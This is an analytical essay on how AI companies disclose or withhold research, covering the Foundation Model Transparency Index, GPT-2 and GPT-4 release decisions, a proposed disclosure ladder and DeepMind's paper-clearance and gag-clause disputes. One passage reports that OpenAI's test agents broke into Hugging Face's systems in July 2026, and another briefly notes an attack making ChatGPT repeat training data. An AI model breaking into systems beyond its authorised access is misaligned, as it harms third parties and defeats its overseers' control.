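If companies disclose less than universities do, the movement of scientists into companies could reduce what the public learns. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the conditions behind this movement in *Science*. According to MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research depends on. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* adds that companies now offer individual AI researchers extremely high salaries, although studies of scientific publishing suggest that large collaborations matter more than lone geniuses.

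The Loisel study identified 1,988 authors affiliated with the 317 companies, of whom 38% also held a post at a university or research institute. Only eight people at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500, had written five or more of the papers. Most OpenAI employees are not scientists seeking to publish, so the proportion is not very informative, but eight is a small number for a company that leads its group in citations.

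The dual appointments make it hard to judge how a move affects publishing. A professor who spends two days a week at a company may publish the university work as before and none of the company work, and a count by author would show no change. Scientists who are tired of writing papers may also be the most willing to leave academia. A fair test would follow the same people before and after they moved and compare them with similar colleagues who stayed. Even that test would only count papers, so it could not show whether the scientists had stopped reporting problems.

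### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

An audit checks whether a company has disclosed each item on a list. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which Stanford HAI presented in December 2025 in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

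The index scores each company out of 100. Each question, called an indicator, comes with notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Some indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as the five largest sources of each kind of training data. Others cover the model's abilities and risks, or what happens after release, including how the company enforces its rules for users. The team gathers the evidence, scores it and gives companies a chance to respond.

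| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original list | Original list | Revised list |
| Source of the evidence | Information already public | Reports by the companies | Reports by seven companies; the team's own research for six |

The index itself largely caused the 21-point rise in 2024. The team had searched for public information for the first edition, but for the second it asked companies to submit reports, which contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of this information was easy to provide; several companies gained points by stating that they had not used human workers to create training data.

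### Whether disclosure fell in 2025

Wan and colleagues describe the drop from 58 to 41 as a deterioration, but they also changed the test. They added questions about how companies acquire training data, one of the subjects companies disclose least about. Suppose a company satisfies 50 out of 100 indicators. The auditors then replace 20 of the 100, including 14 that the company satisfied, with 20 harder ones, of which it satisfies 4. Its score falls from 50 to 40, even though it still discloses everything it did before.

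The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, with 14 points each. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not supply a report, so the team had to find the evidence itself. Those companies may have lost points for information they had published in obscure places, which they would have earned by supplying a report.

There is still good evidence that some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its training in 2024 but no longer did so in 2025. The scores of individual companies point the same way:

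| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The same new questions applied to all six companies. The changes of 2 to 6 points could easily be due to the revised list, but it would be odd if the revision alone lowered Meta's score by 29 points and Amazon's by only 2. Mistral did not submit a report, which may explain part of its fall, but Anthropic did not submit one either and lost only 5 points. The averages are best read separately, not as a trend, while the large individual falls probably reflect real declines of uncertain size.

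### What companies disclose least

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. The first two are design information that a competitor could use, so the theory of secrecy predicts that companies would guard them. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to change this.

Companies were more willing to disclose evaluation information. Most published a wide range of tests of their leading models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Only some let outside evaluators examine the model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, so even accurately reported results may not show how it would do on new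 ones.

Information about use and impact is harder to classify. A company may want to hide from competitors its records of how many customers it has and how they use the product. The same records show how often people rely on the model for medical advice or are harmed by it, and Strauss and colleagues say academics lack them.

IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. Companies can therefore sell products and still disclose a lot. Business customers may encourage disclosure by insisting on documents before they sign a contract, while most people who use a chatbot never ask for any. Three companies are too few to establish that business customers have this effect, and Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency.

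Developers that released their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking puts pressure on the worst performers but hardly anyone else.

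The total score is a poor measure of safety disclosure. Companies earn points for describing their energy use and data-retention policies as well as their risk tests, so two companies with 40 points may have disclosed entirely different things. Points also don't depend on what a disclosure reveals, so a developer that fully reports a dangerous flaw can score higher than one with a safer model and a short system card.

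### Agents built on documented models

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. The AI Agent Index, a separate academic audit, found that only 4 of 30 such products had formal safety documents of their own.

Many of the others run on models that do have a system card, but that card covers only part of the risk. Suppose a developer finds that a model answers 2% of test questions wrongly, and another company then builds an agent by connecting the model to a customer's email account. If the agent takes 50 steps to complete a job and each has an independent 2% chance of error, it will make at least one mistake in 64% of jobs, and some of those mistakes may be emails that can't be unsent. The risk depends on the tools and permissions the second company has added and on whether a person approves each step, so a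 document about the agent should include those details.

Some of the other 26 companies may have tested their agents thoroughly and shared the results only with customers, so the missing documents do not prove a lack of testing. Outsiders cannot distinguish these companies from ones that did not test, and economic theory predicts that bad results will stay hidden in that situation.

### How long the public waits

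An audit records whether a document exists on the day of the audit, but users also need to know whether it existed when they started to rely on the product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card. The company told the technology news site TechCrunch that it regarded the release as experimental, had already tested the model's safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

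Three weeks is short compared with the eight months DeepSeek took to give a fuller account of R1's safety. Google's reason is defensible for a small trial, because the model may change before its final release and the card could soon be out of date. It is less convincing for a model that the public can already use, because users face the same risks whether or not the company calls the product experimental. An auditor checking in May 2025 would have found a card and recorded no problem.

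Accidents are another way to measure delay. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had publicly linked it to its own agents. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

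The victim told the public first because it could see the damage and had customers to warn, whereas OpenAI first had to discover that the attackers were its own agents. If the agents had done something equally alarming inside OpenAI's own network, no other company could have reported it. Public lists of AI incidents therefore probably overrepresent cases with an outside victim.

The other case took much longer to come to light. The entry into an Australian Medicare portal dates from June 2026, but the government received a report of it only in September. A gap of about three months can mean that a company noticed late or that it knew and waited. The two dates alone cannot settle which, and the answer matters, because better monitoring would shorten the first kind of delay and a legal deadline the second. (A later section covers the reporting duties that now exist.)

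### Unwritten findings and the question of cause

All these methods start from public material, so they cannot detect a result that never left the company. A developer that ran sixty safety tests and published only the six best would look the same as one that ran six and published them all. Asking each developer how many tests it ran would distinguish them, but only if both had kept records and answered honestly.

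Some findings never reach even an internal report. An engineer may notice that a model behaves strangely and change the training without recording the problem. This is often sensible, since nobody can document every fault in an unfinished system. The omission can also be deliberate, to avoid creating evidence that could be used in court. Insiders' accounts, including reports of papers that managers blocked, can reveal individual cases but not how many others there were.

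The counts do not show that commercialising research caused the lack of disclosure. The Loisel study has no comparison group of similar teams that did not commercialise their work. University researchers publish more, but their careers depend on publishing. The comparison by Strauss and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect because it includes both companies and universities, but the two groups also differ in their access to data and computing power.

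Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Between 2020 and 2025, AI companies became more commercial, their models became more capable, copyright holders sued them and governments began to write rules. Any of these could have made a company more cautious about what it published. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points in a period when the company also reorganised its AI work.

A stronger study would follow research teams from before they had a product until after they began to sell it, with access to their internal test results throughout. Comparing them with similar teams that stayed in universities would show how much disclosure had changed for other reasons. The study's investigators would also need to know why a team withheld a result, because some findings could help people misuse a system, and a university might withhold those too.

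## Withholding AI research to prevent misuse, and telling that motive from competition

Some AI research could help people who want to do harm, and a laboratory may withhold it for that reason even if it has nothing to sell. For example, a criminal could use a model that writes convincing text to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. But a company worried about competitors would often withhold the same things, and safety is a more attractive reason to give in public than profit.

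### Weighing attackers against defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a result helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

A paper does not help attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from other attackers, or who lack the skill or equipment to use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who can use the result but would not otherwise have known it. Which attackers these are depends on what the researchers release. A scientific idea helps skilled groups that can write their own code, the code helps less skilled groups, and the weights help groups that cannot afford to train a model.

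Defenders benefit from publication only if they would not have found the result on their own. How much they benefit then depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how easily it can spread.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 criminal groups want to use a new technique, each would do 10 units of damage with it, and only 5 could work it out for themselves. Without publication, the damage is 50 units. A paper that all 20 can follow would raise it to 200 if defences didn't improve, so publishing reduces the damage only if the resulting defences prevent more than three quarters of that 200. If 15 of the groups could work out the technique for themselves, the damage without publication would be 150 units, and the defences would need to prevent more than a quarter.

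Software flaws often meet even the stricter condition. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Security researchers therefore tend to publish flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often harder to fix, because AI systems can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Warning the public may also make people distrust genuine messages.

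Automatic detection offers only partial protection against misuse. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to develop a detector for such text. When the team removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

The defenders are also often large technology companies, whose own researchers may well make the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not count publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a paper that helps attackers somewhat may still be worth publishing.

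Researchers often defend publication by saying another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a common rule, but a laboratory that cannot influence the others may give up a publication and prevent little harm.

The framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse. A warning about a fault in a system is different because it usually helps users more than attackers. If the four researchers with the cheaper training method published the 40 false claims in their test, a criminal would learn little from them. A list of prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards would be more dangerous, but the researchers could report how often the prompts worked without publishing the list.

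### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also keeps out people who would look for faults or build defences. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first thought models like GPT-2 were not dangerous and criticised OpenAI for delaying its release. When his own team published a similar model, he accepted that it carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against them.

Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restrictions could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They also want an established process for deciding what to withhold, so that laboratories cannot cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

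A laboratory can meet part of this objection by giving vetted researchers what it withholds from the public. But researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering results without fear of losing access. Even a neutral board could overlook useful people. Such a board, for example, would have struggled to identify in advance the researchers who took work on DuPont's engineered mice in new directions.

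### OpenAI's charter and GPT-2

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to openness. Simon Willison, a programmer who compared versions of its mission statement, found that OpenAI dropped a sentence in 2018 about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". In its charter of the same year, OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI did not mention competition in this forecast, although elsewhere in the charter it anticipated needing substantial resources.

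OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, on 14 February 2019. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The larger versions followed in stages. (Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and a model with more of them is usually more capable.)

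| 2019 | Parameters in the newly released model | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs and a basic detection tool |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models, and a report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and an improved detector |

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics who worked on language as largely negative, with some suspecting that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could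 only progress sustainably if researchers considered the effects of releasing their models.

OpenAI gathered evidence while it delayed the release of the full GPT-2 model. In August, it announced that four research institutions were studying the model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the next one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. But a developer that compares each model only with the one before could approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

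Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Suppose a website checks 1,000 articles, 10 of them written by a machine, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human articles. It will flag about 59 articles, about 50 of them written by people.

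In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This result does not show whether the original fear was justified. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have prevented some harm, or people may have misused the smaller models without anyone noticing.

### How long the delay could work

OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2, so a skilled group with enough computing power could try to rebuild the model. By August 2019, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. By November, other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example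 of a staged release.

The students showed that withholding the weights could not stop a capable attacker for long. It could still have delayed people who lacked the skill or money to train a model, though for GPT-2 by nine months at most. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that decisions should take account of all potential attackers, not only the most capable.

Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, which the company first offered only through a hosted service. The model's weights leaked 12 days later.

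### A company with a product

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm called OpenAI LP. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. According to TechCrunch, investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Fortune (2019) reported a very large investment by Microsoft in July.

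OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November, after Microsoft had invested in the company. This suggests that it had not withheld them to prepare for business, since releasing the weights would not protect a valuable product. But the model may have had little commercial value by then, because others had released larger ones.

GPT-3, a much more capable model, became OpenAI's first commercial product, sold through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) dates the launch to 11 June 2020. Access was free for the first two months, in a private trial. OpenAI did not release the weights, and its first stated reason for selling access instead was to help pay for its work.

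OpenAI also gave a safety reason for selling access to the model instead of releasing it openly. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, it said it could cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam, but could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to be harmful. This control is a real advantage, but an interface also lets a company charge for the model, so one would expect a company to sell access whether it wanted to prevent misuse or make money.

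### GPT-4 and the two reasons in one sentence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons, but did not say which reason applied to which item.

The GPT-4 Technical Report compares GPT-4 with other models on many tests and describes GPT-4's limitations, such as inventing facts. OpenAI also included a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and released the software it used to run tests.

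One graph shows how a developer can publish evidence without the design behind it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller training runs. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the smaller runs. The graph shows that the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's computing power equals 1, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing power the company used.

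Outside researchers therefore judged the report very differently. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticises the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture, and offers only guesses about how the model works. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the report with setting a precedent by presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. Both judgements are reasonable, because the first is about design information and the second is about evaluation and risk information.

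Some critics worried that withholding design details would also harm safety by making safeguards harder to develop, according to a news report excerpted on downes.ca. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a broader argument for secrecy. He told The Verge, in an interview quoted by Boucher, that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful for open release to make sense. Less than two years later, in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology and admitted that DeepSeek had reduced its lead (Fortune, 2025). By then OpenAI faced stronger competition from an open model, although AI had not become less powerful.

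### Restricted release in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 rewrite of its principles allows for periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interprets this as reserving the right to restrict access to models for safety or security reasons. On that reading, the clause is about who may use a model, whereas the 2018 charter predicted that OpenAI would publish less research.

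A company can withhold some of a model's abilities and release the rest. Suppose a developer's new model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The developer could sell a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and give the full abilities only to a small group of vetted testers. It could widen access once defenders had repaired the flaws the model can find.

Critics of the GPT-2 decision complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence. If outside evaluators measured the cyber model's abilities before its release, the developer would have evidence to answer a similar complaint.

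Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports giving a model that can find software flaws to defenders first. They can then patch their own software, which is easier than changing how people recognise a voice. But the advantage lasts only until attackers obtain a similar model, and a small organisation not chosen as a tester may be the least prepared when they do.

### Tests of motive

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can check whether its conduct fits the reason it gives. Four questions are useful.

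| Question | GPT-2 | GPT-4's design details |
|---|---|---|
| Does the withheld item help attackers, or only rivals? | The weights would help attackers who could not train a model themselves | Most details would help only organisations able to pay for a very large training run |
| Do vetted outsiders get it? | Four institutions studied the full model before its release | OpenAI planned to share more details with third parties but did not name them |
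| Does the company give a specific reason? | Yes, malicious uses such as fake news | Competition and safety together, without a reason for each item |
| Does the withholding end when the hazard does? | OpenAI released the weights after nine months | OpenAI set no date or condition |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits a concern about misuse fairly well. Competition is probably the better explanation for withholding GPT-4's design details, because a rival laboratory could use the model's size to plan its own training, while a fraudster could do nothing with it. OpenAI had a much better safety reason to withhold GPT-4's weights, since anyone with the weights and suitable computers could have run the model without its safeguards.

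It is harder to tell whether an item helps attackers or only rivals if a rival might be dangerous. Someone who shares Sutskever's view of future AI could argue that helping any competitor catch up increases the risk, because the competitor may be careless. This argument may be sincere, but it would justify hiding almost every technical advance. A company that relies on it should at least be willing to share its safety methods with competitors, since it expects them to build powerful systems anyway.

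The timing of a release helps reveal the motive for withholding research only when the hazard and the commercial value end at different times. If a competitor publishes a similar model, withholding the original no longer prevents much misuse or protects much profit. This is roughly what happened with GPT-2, so its release in November 2019 fits either motive. A flaw that everyone has patched would be a clearer case, because publishing its details would no longer help attackers. A company that still refused to publish them would probably have a reason other than preventing misuse.

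A specific reason is also easier to give than to verify. A company can describe a frightening misuse without showing that it is likely, as EFF complained about GPT-2. A company may have an honest reason to be vague, because explaining exactly why a result is dangerous may give attackers the idea. Outside reviewers who have seen the result can then help by confirming that the danger is real.

The restrictions on the invented cyber model would do well on the first three questions if the developer explained the restrictions publicly. The withheld ability would help attackers, and vetted testers would have access to it. Outsiders would have to wait to see whether the restrictions ended when the hazard did. The developer would lose fairly little revenue, since it could still sell the model for all other uses, so the restrictions wouldn't show what it would do if safety required giving up most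 of its sales.

### A ladder of disclosure

A company could make its motives easier to check by recording what it withholds and why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposed such a system, which separates the evidence for a safety claim from the capability that the research creates. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug.

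The proposal has four levels of disclosure. The last column applies them to the four researchers' deception test.

| Level | What the developer releases | The deception test |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, lawful data, the test procedure, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | All the conversations and the comparison with ordinary training |
| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks | The results, without the prompts that best provoke false claims |
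| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders | The model's weights, for researchers who repeat the test |
| Delayed release | A notice and a reason now, and the material once the risk has fallen | The provoking prompts, after the team has fixed the fault |

For each restriction, a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would set out who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and serious the harm is, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. The committee would then choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Its members would sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee with at least half new members.

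Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to give a separate reason for withholding GPT-4's size, hardware and training data, and a date for reconsidering each. But the ladder also allows developers to withhold commercial secrets, and they do not have to record in the log whether their reason was misuse or competition. Requiring this would help readers more than adding another level to the ladder. Companies could also use their own safety teams instead of the outside expert when the relevant knowledge was proprietary, although major safety claims would still need a named external reviewer.

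The controlled-access level depends on outsiders repeating the tests, which seems rare. Navaie checked ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even the upper estimate for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

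## Accounts from inside AI companies of how papers are cleared

The people who produced a result may know why their company withheld it, while outsiders have to guess. Researchers at large AI companies normally need their employer's permission before submitting a paper. Managers, and sometimes lawyers and press officers, read the draft and can ask for changes, delay it or stop it. Most of what the public knows about this process comes from current and former staff. Many of them speak anonymously, and several of those who give their names now work for a competitor.

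Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that technology firms spent a decade recruiting academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leading firms began asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked.

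### Google's rules before 2025

Google's best-known dispute over a paper began in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, when Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at the company, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, Google demanded that she retract it and remove her name, although colleagues later wrote that the company's internal reviewers had already approved it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Margaret Mitchell, another ethicist, whom Google dismissed, said the company had claimed "FULL say over what we published".

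Gebru and Mitchell have a grievance against Google, but they described their own cases under their own names. The colleagues who confirmed the earlier approval took a risk, because they still worked at the company.

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, distanced itself from a paper arguing that a superintelligent AI could be fatal to humanity, but did not stop its publication. Marcus Hutter, a DeepMind researcher who also held a university post, had co-written it. When Vice reported on the paper, DeepMind said that it had been listed there in error and that Hutter had done the work as an academic. Gebru has said that when she asked to publish under a different affiliation, she "was met with laughter".

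Google adopted a broader rule in response to competition. In February 2023, Dean told staff at a meeting that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report that May, which relied on unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Taken literally, the rule would delay papers on successful methods until launch and keep failed methods from ever being published, even if they had failed because of a safety problem. Google probably did not apply the rule that strictly, since it continued to publish a great deal of research. In April 2023, it merged Google Brain into DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory.

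### What DeepMind's scientists say it held back

The fullest account of DeepMind's current rules is a Financial Times report from April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that it cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Authors had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers held some papers for up to six months and refused to release others. (Gemini is Google's main family of AI models.)

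The scientists were describing several different restrictions:

| What DeepMind reportedly held back | Kind of information | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| "Strategic" papers on generative AI, for up to six months | Mostly design | Rival laboratories |
| Sensitive details of the Gemini models | Mostly design | Rival laboratories |
| Comparisons in which Gemini did badly | Evaluation | Customers choosing a model |
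| Weaknesses in ChatGPT | Risk | OpenAI, ChatGPT's users and possibly attackers |

The restrictions on design information are what one would expect from a company protecting its methods. If AI techniques go out of date within 6 to 12 months, a six-month embargo removes at least half of a paper's value to competitors. One current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper today.

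Holding back unflattering comparisons is closer to what drug companies did with failed antidepressant trials. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said this happened to work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Such a comparison need not concern safety. It might be about mathematics or translation, where a customer who chose the wrong model would lose money but come to no harm.

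The clearest report of a withheld safety finding, and also the most disputed, concerns the blocked work on ChatGPT. ITdaily says DeepMind stopped publications on the flaws of other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. Someone close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers on security flaws and publishes them once the system's maker has had a chance to fix the problem.

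DeepMind had published such work before. In November 2023, a team from DeepMind and several universities described an attack that made ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, after giving OpenAI 90 days to respond. DeepMind evidently had no blanket ban at that time, but managers could still have refused a particular paper later.

Seven sources who knew the review process at first hand broadly agree, which is stronger evidence than a single account. But they have an interest in looser rules, and one of them called a ban on publishing "a career killer". The report also did not establish how many papers DeepMind had blocked, so the safety findings may have amounted to one or two drafts in several years. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The two sides therefore agree that the rules are tighter and disagree mainly about whether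 they stop safety findings from being published.

Google also limits how soon its staff can take their knowledge elsewhere. The Tom's Hardware article *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* describes contracts that can bar DeepMind employees from joining a competitor for up to a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had become a vice-president at Microsoft, said that someone from DeepMind asked him every week how to escape these terms. Microsoft competes with Google for the same people. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used such clauses selectively.

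### Nicholas Carlini's reasons for leaving

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems and helped develop the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. His account, *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), is more useful than most because it is signed and first-hand, and because he works on security. He says getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

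Carlini thinks research on AI's security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of both publicity language and legal hedging. He says DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs. He exempts his colleagues and immediate managers from the criticism.

Carlini's complaint would not show up in a count of papers. He says that from the outside he might have seemed to be publishing normally. A less stubborn or less well-known researcher might have given up on the same papers, and a count could not distinguish a paper that someone abandoned from one that nobody thought of writing. His remark about hedging suggests that reviewers can also soften the description of a flaw. This leaves the number of papers unchanged but may hide the flaw as much as delaying the paper would.

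Carlini did not publish the specifics of his complaints because he saw no compelling public interest in them, so readers cannot tell which papers DeepMind obstructed or what reasons it gave. He was about to join Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him some reason to describe the move favourably. But he had seriously considered founding a security non-profit instead, and he says he does not fully trust Anthropic and committed to only one year there. His account is good evidence that the review process had become an obstacle to security research, but not of how much research it stopped.

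### A lifetime ban on criticism

Contracts can also discourage staff from talking about concerns they cannot publish. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that DeepMind employees in Britain were protesting against a clause that bars them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The Post had seen a contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals.

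IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes how the clause became public. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the clause's text from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it had no exemption for whistleblowing and that he had raised this formally in September without result. Other employees then checked their contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion.

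A non-disclosure agreement protects information, whereas a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if the critic reveals nothing secret. The two are easy to confuse, and the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses "NDA", which usually means a non-disclosure agreement, as short for "non-disparagement agreement". A former employee whom Google released from a non-disparagement clause could say that the company's safety testing was poor, but she might still break a duty of confidence if she described an unpublished test to prove it.

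Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said on 3 November that the company had removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new staff. Google did not say whether it would change existing contracts, as the employees want. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from similar terms, after Vox reported that people who refused to sign them risked losing shares they had already earned.

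British law makes a contract term void if it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and the law sets stricter conditions for telling a newspaper than for telling the employer. An employee worried about a model's behaviour may well not know whether the concern qualifies for protection. One of the Post's sources said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

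The clause's existence is well documented, since the Post saw it, Kirsch posted it and Google has not denied it. Its effect on safety information is much less certain. In NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one employee says staff disclosures are often the only way the public learns about harms, but the reported complaints do not identify a specific finding the clause has suppressed. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* shows that Liguori and Kirsch objected mainly to how armed forces might use Google's models, and both were willing to criticise the company publicly anyway.

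Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) also points out that criticising an employer does not make someone an impartial judge. An employee can misjudge a risk, lack part of the context or disagree with a lawful business decision. Others therefore have reason to check a warning, which they can do only if they hear it.

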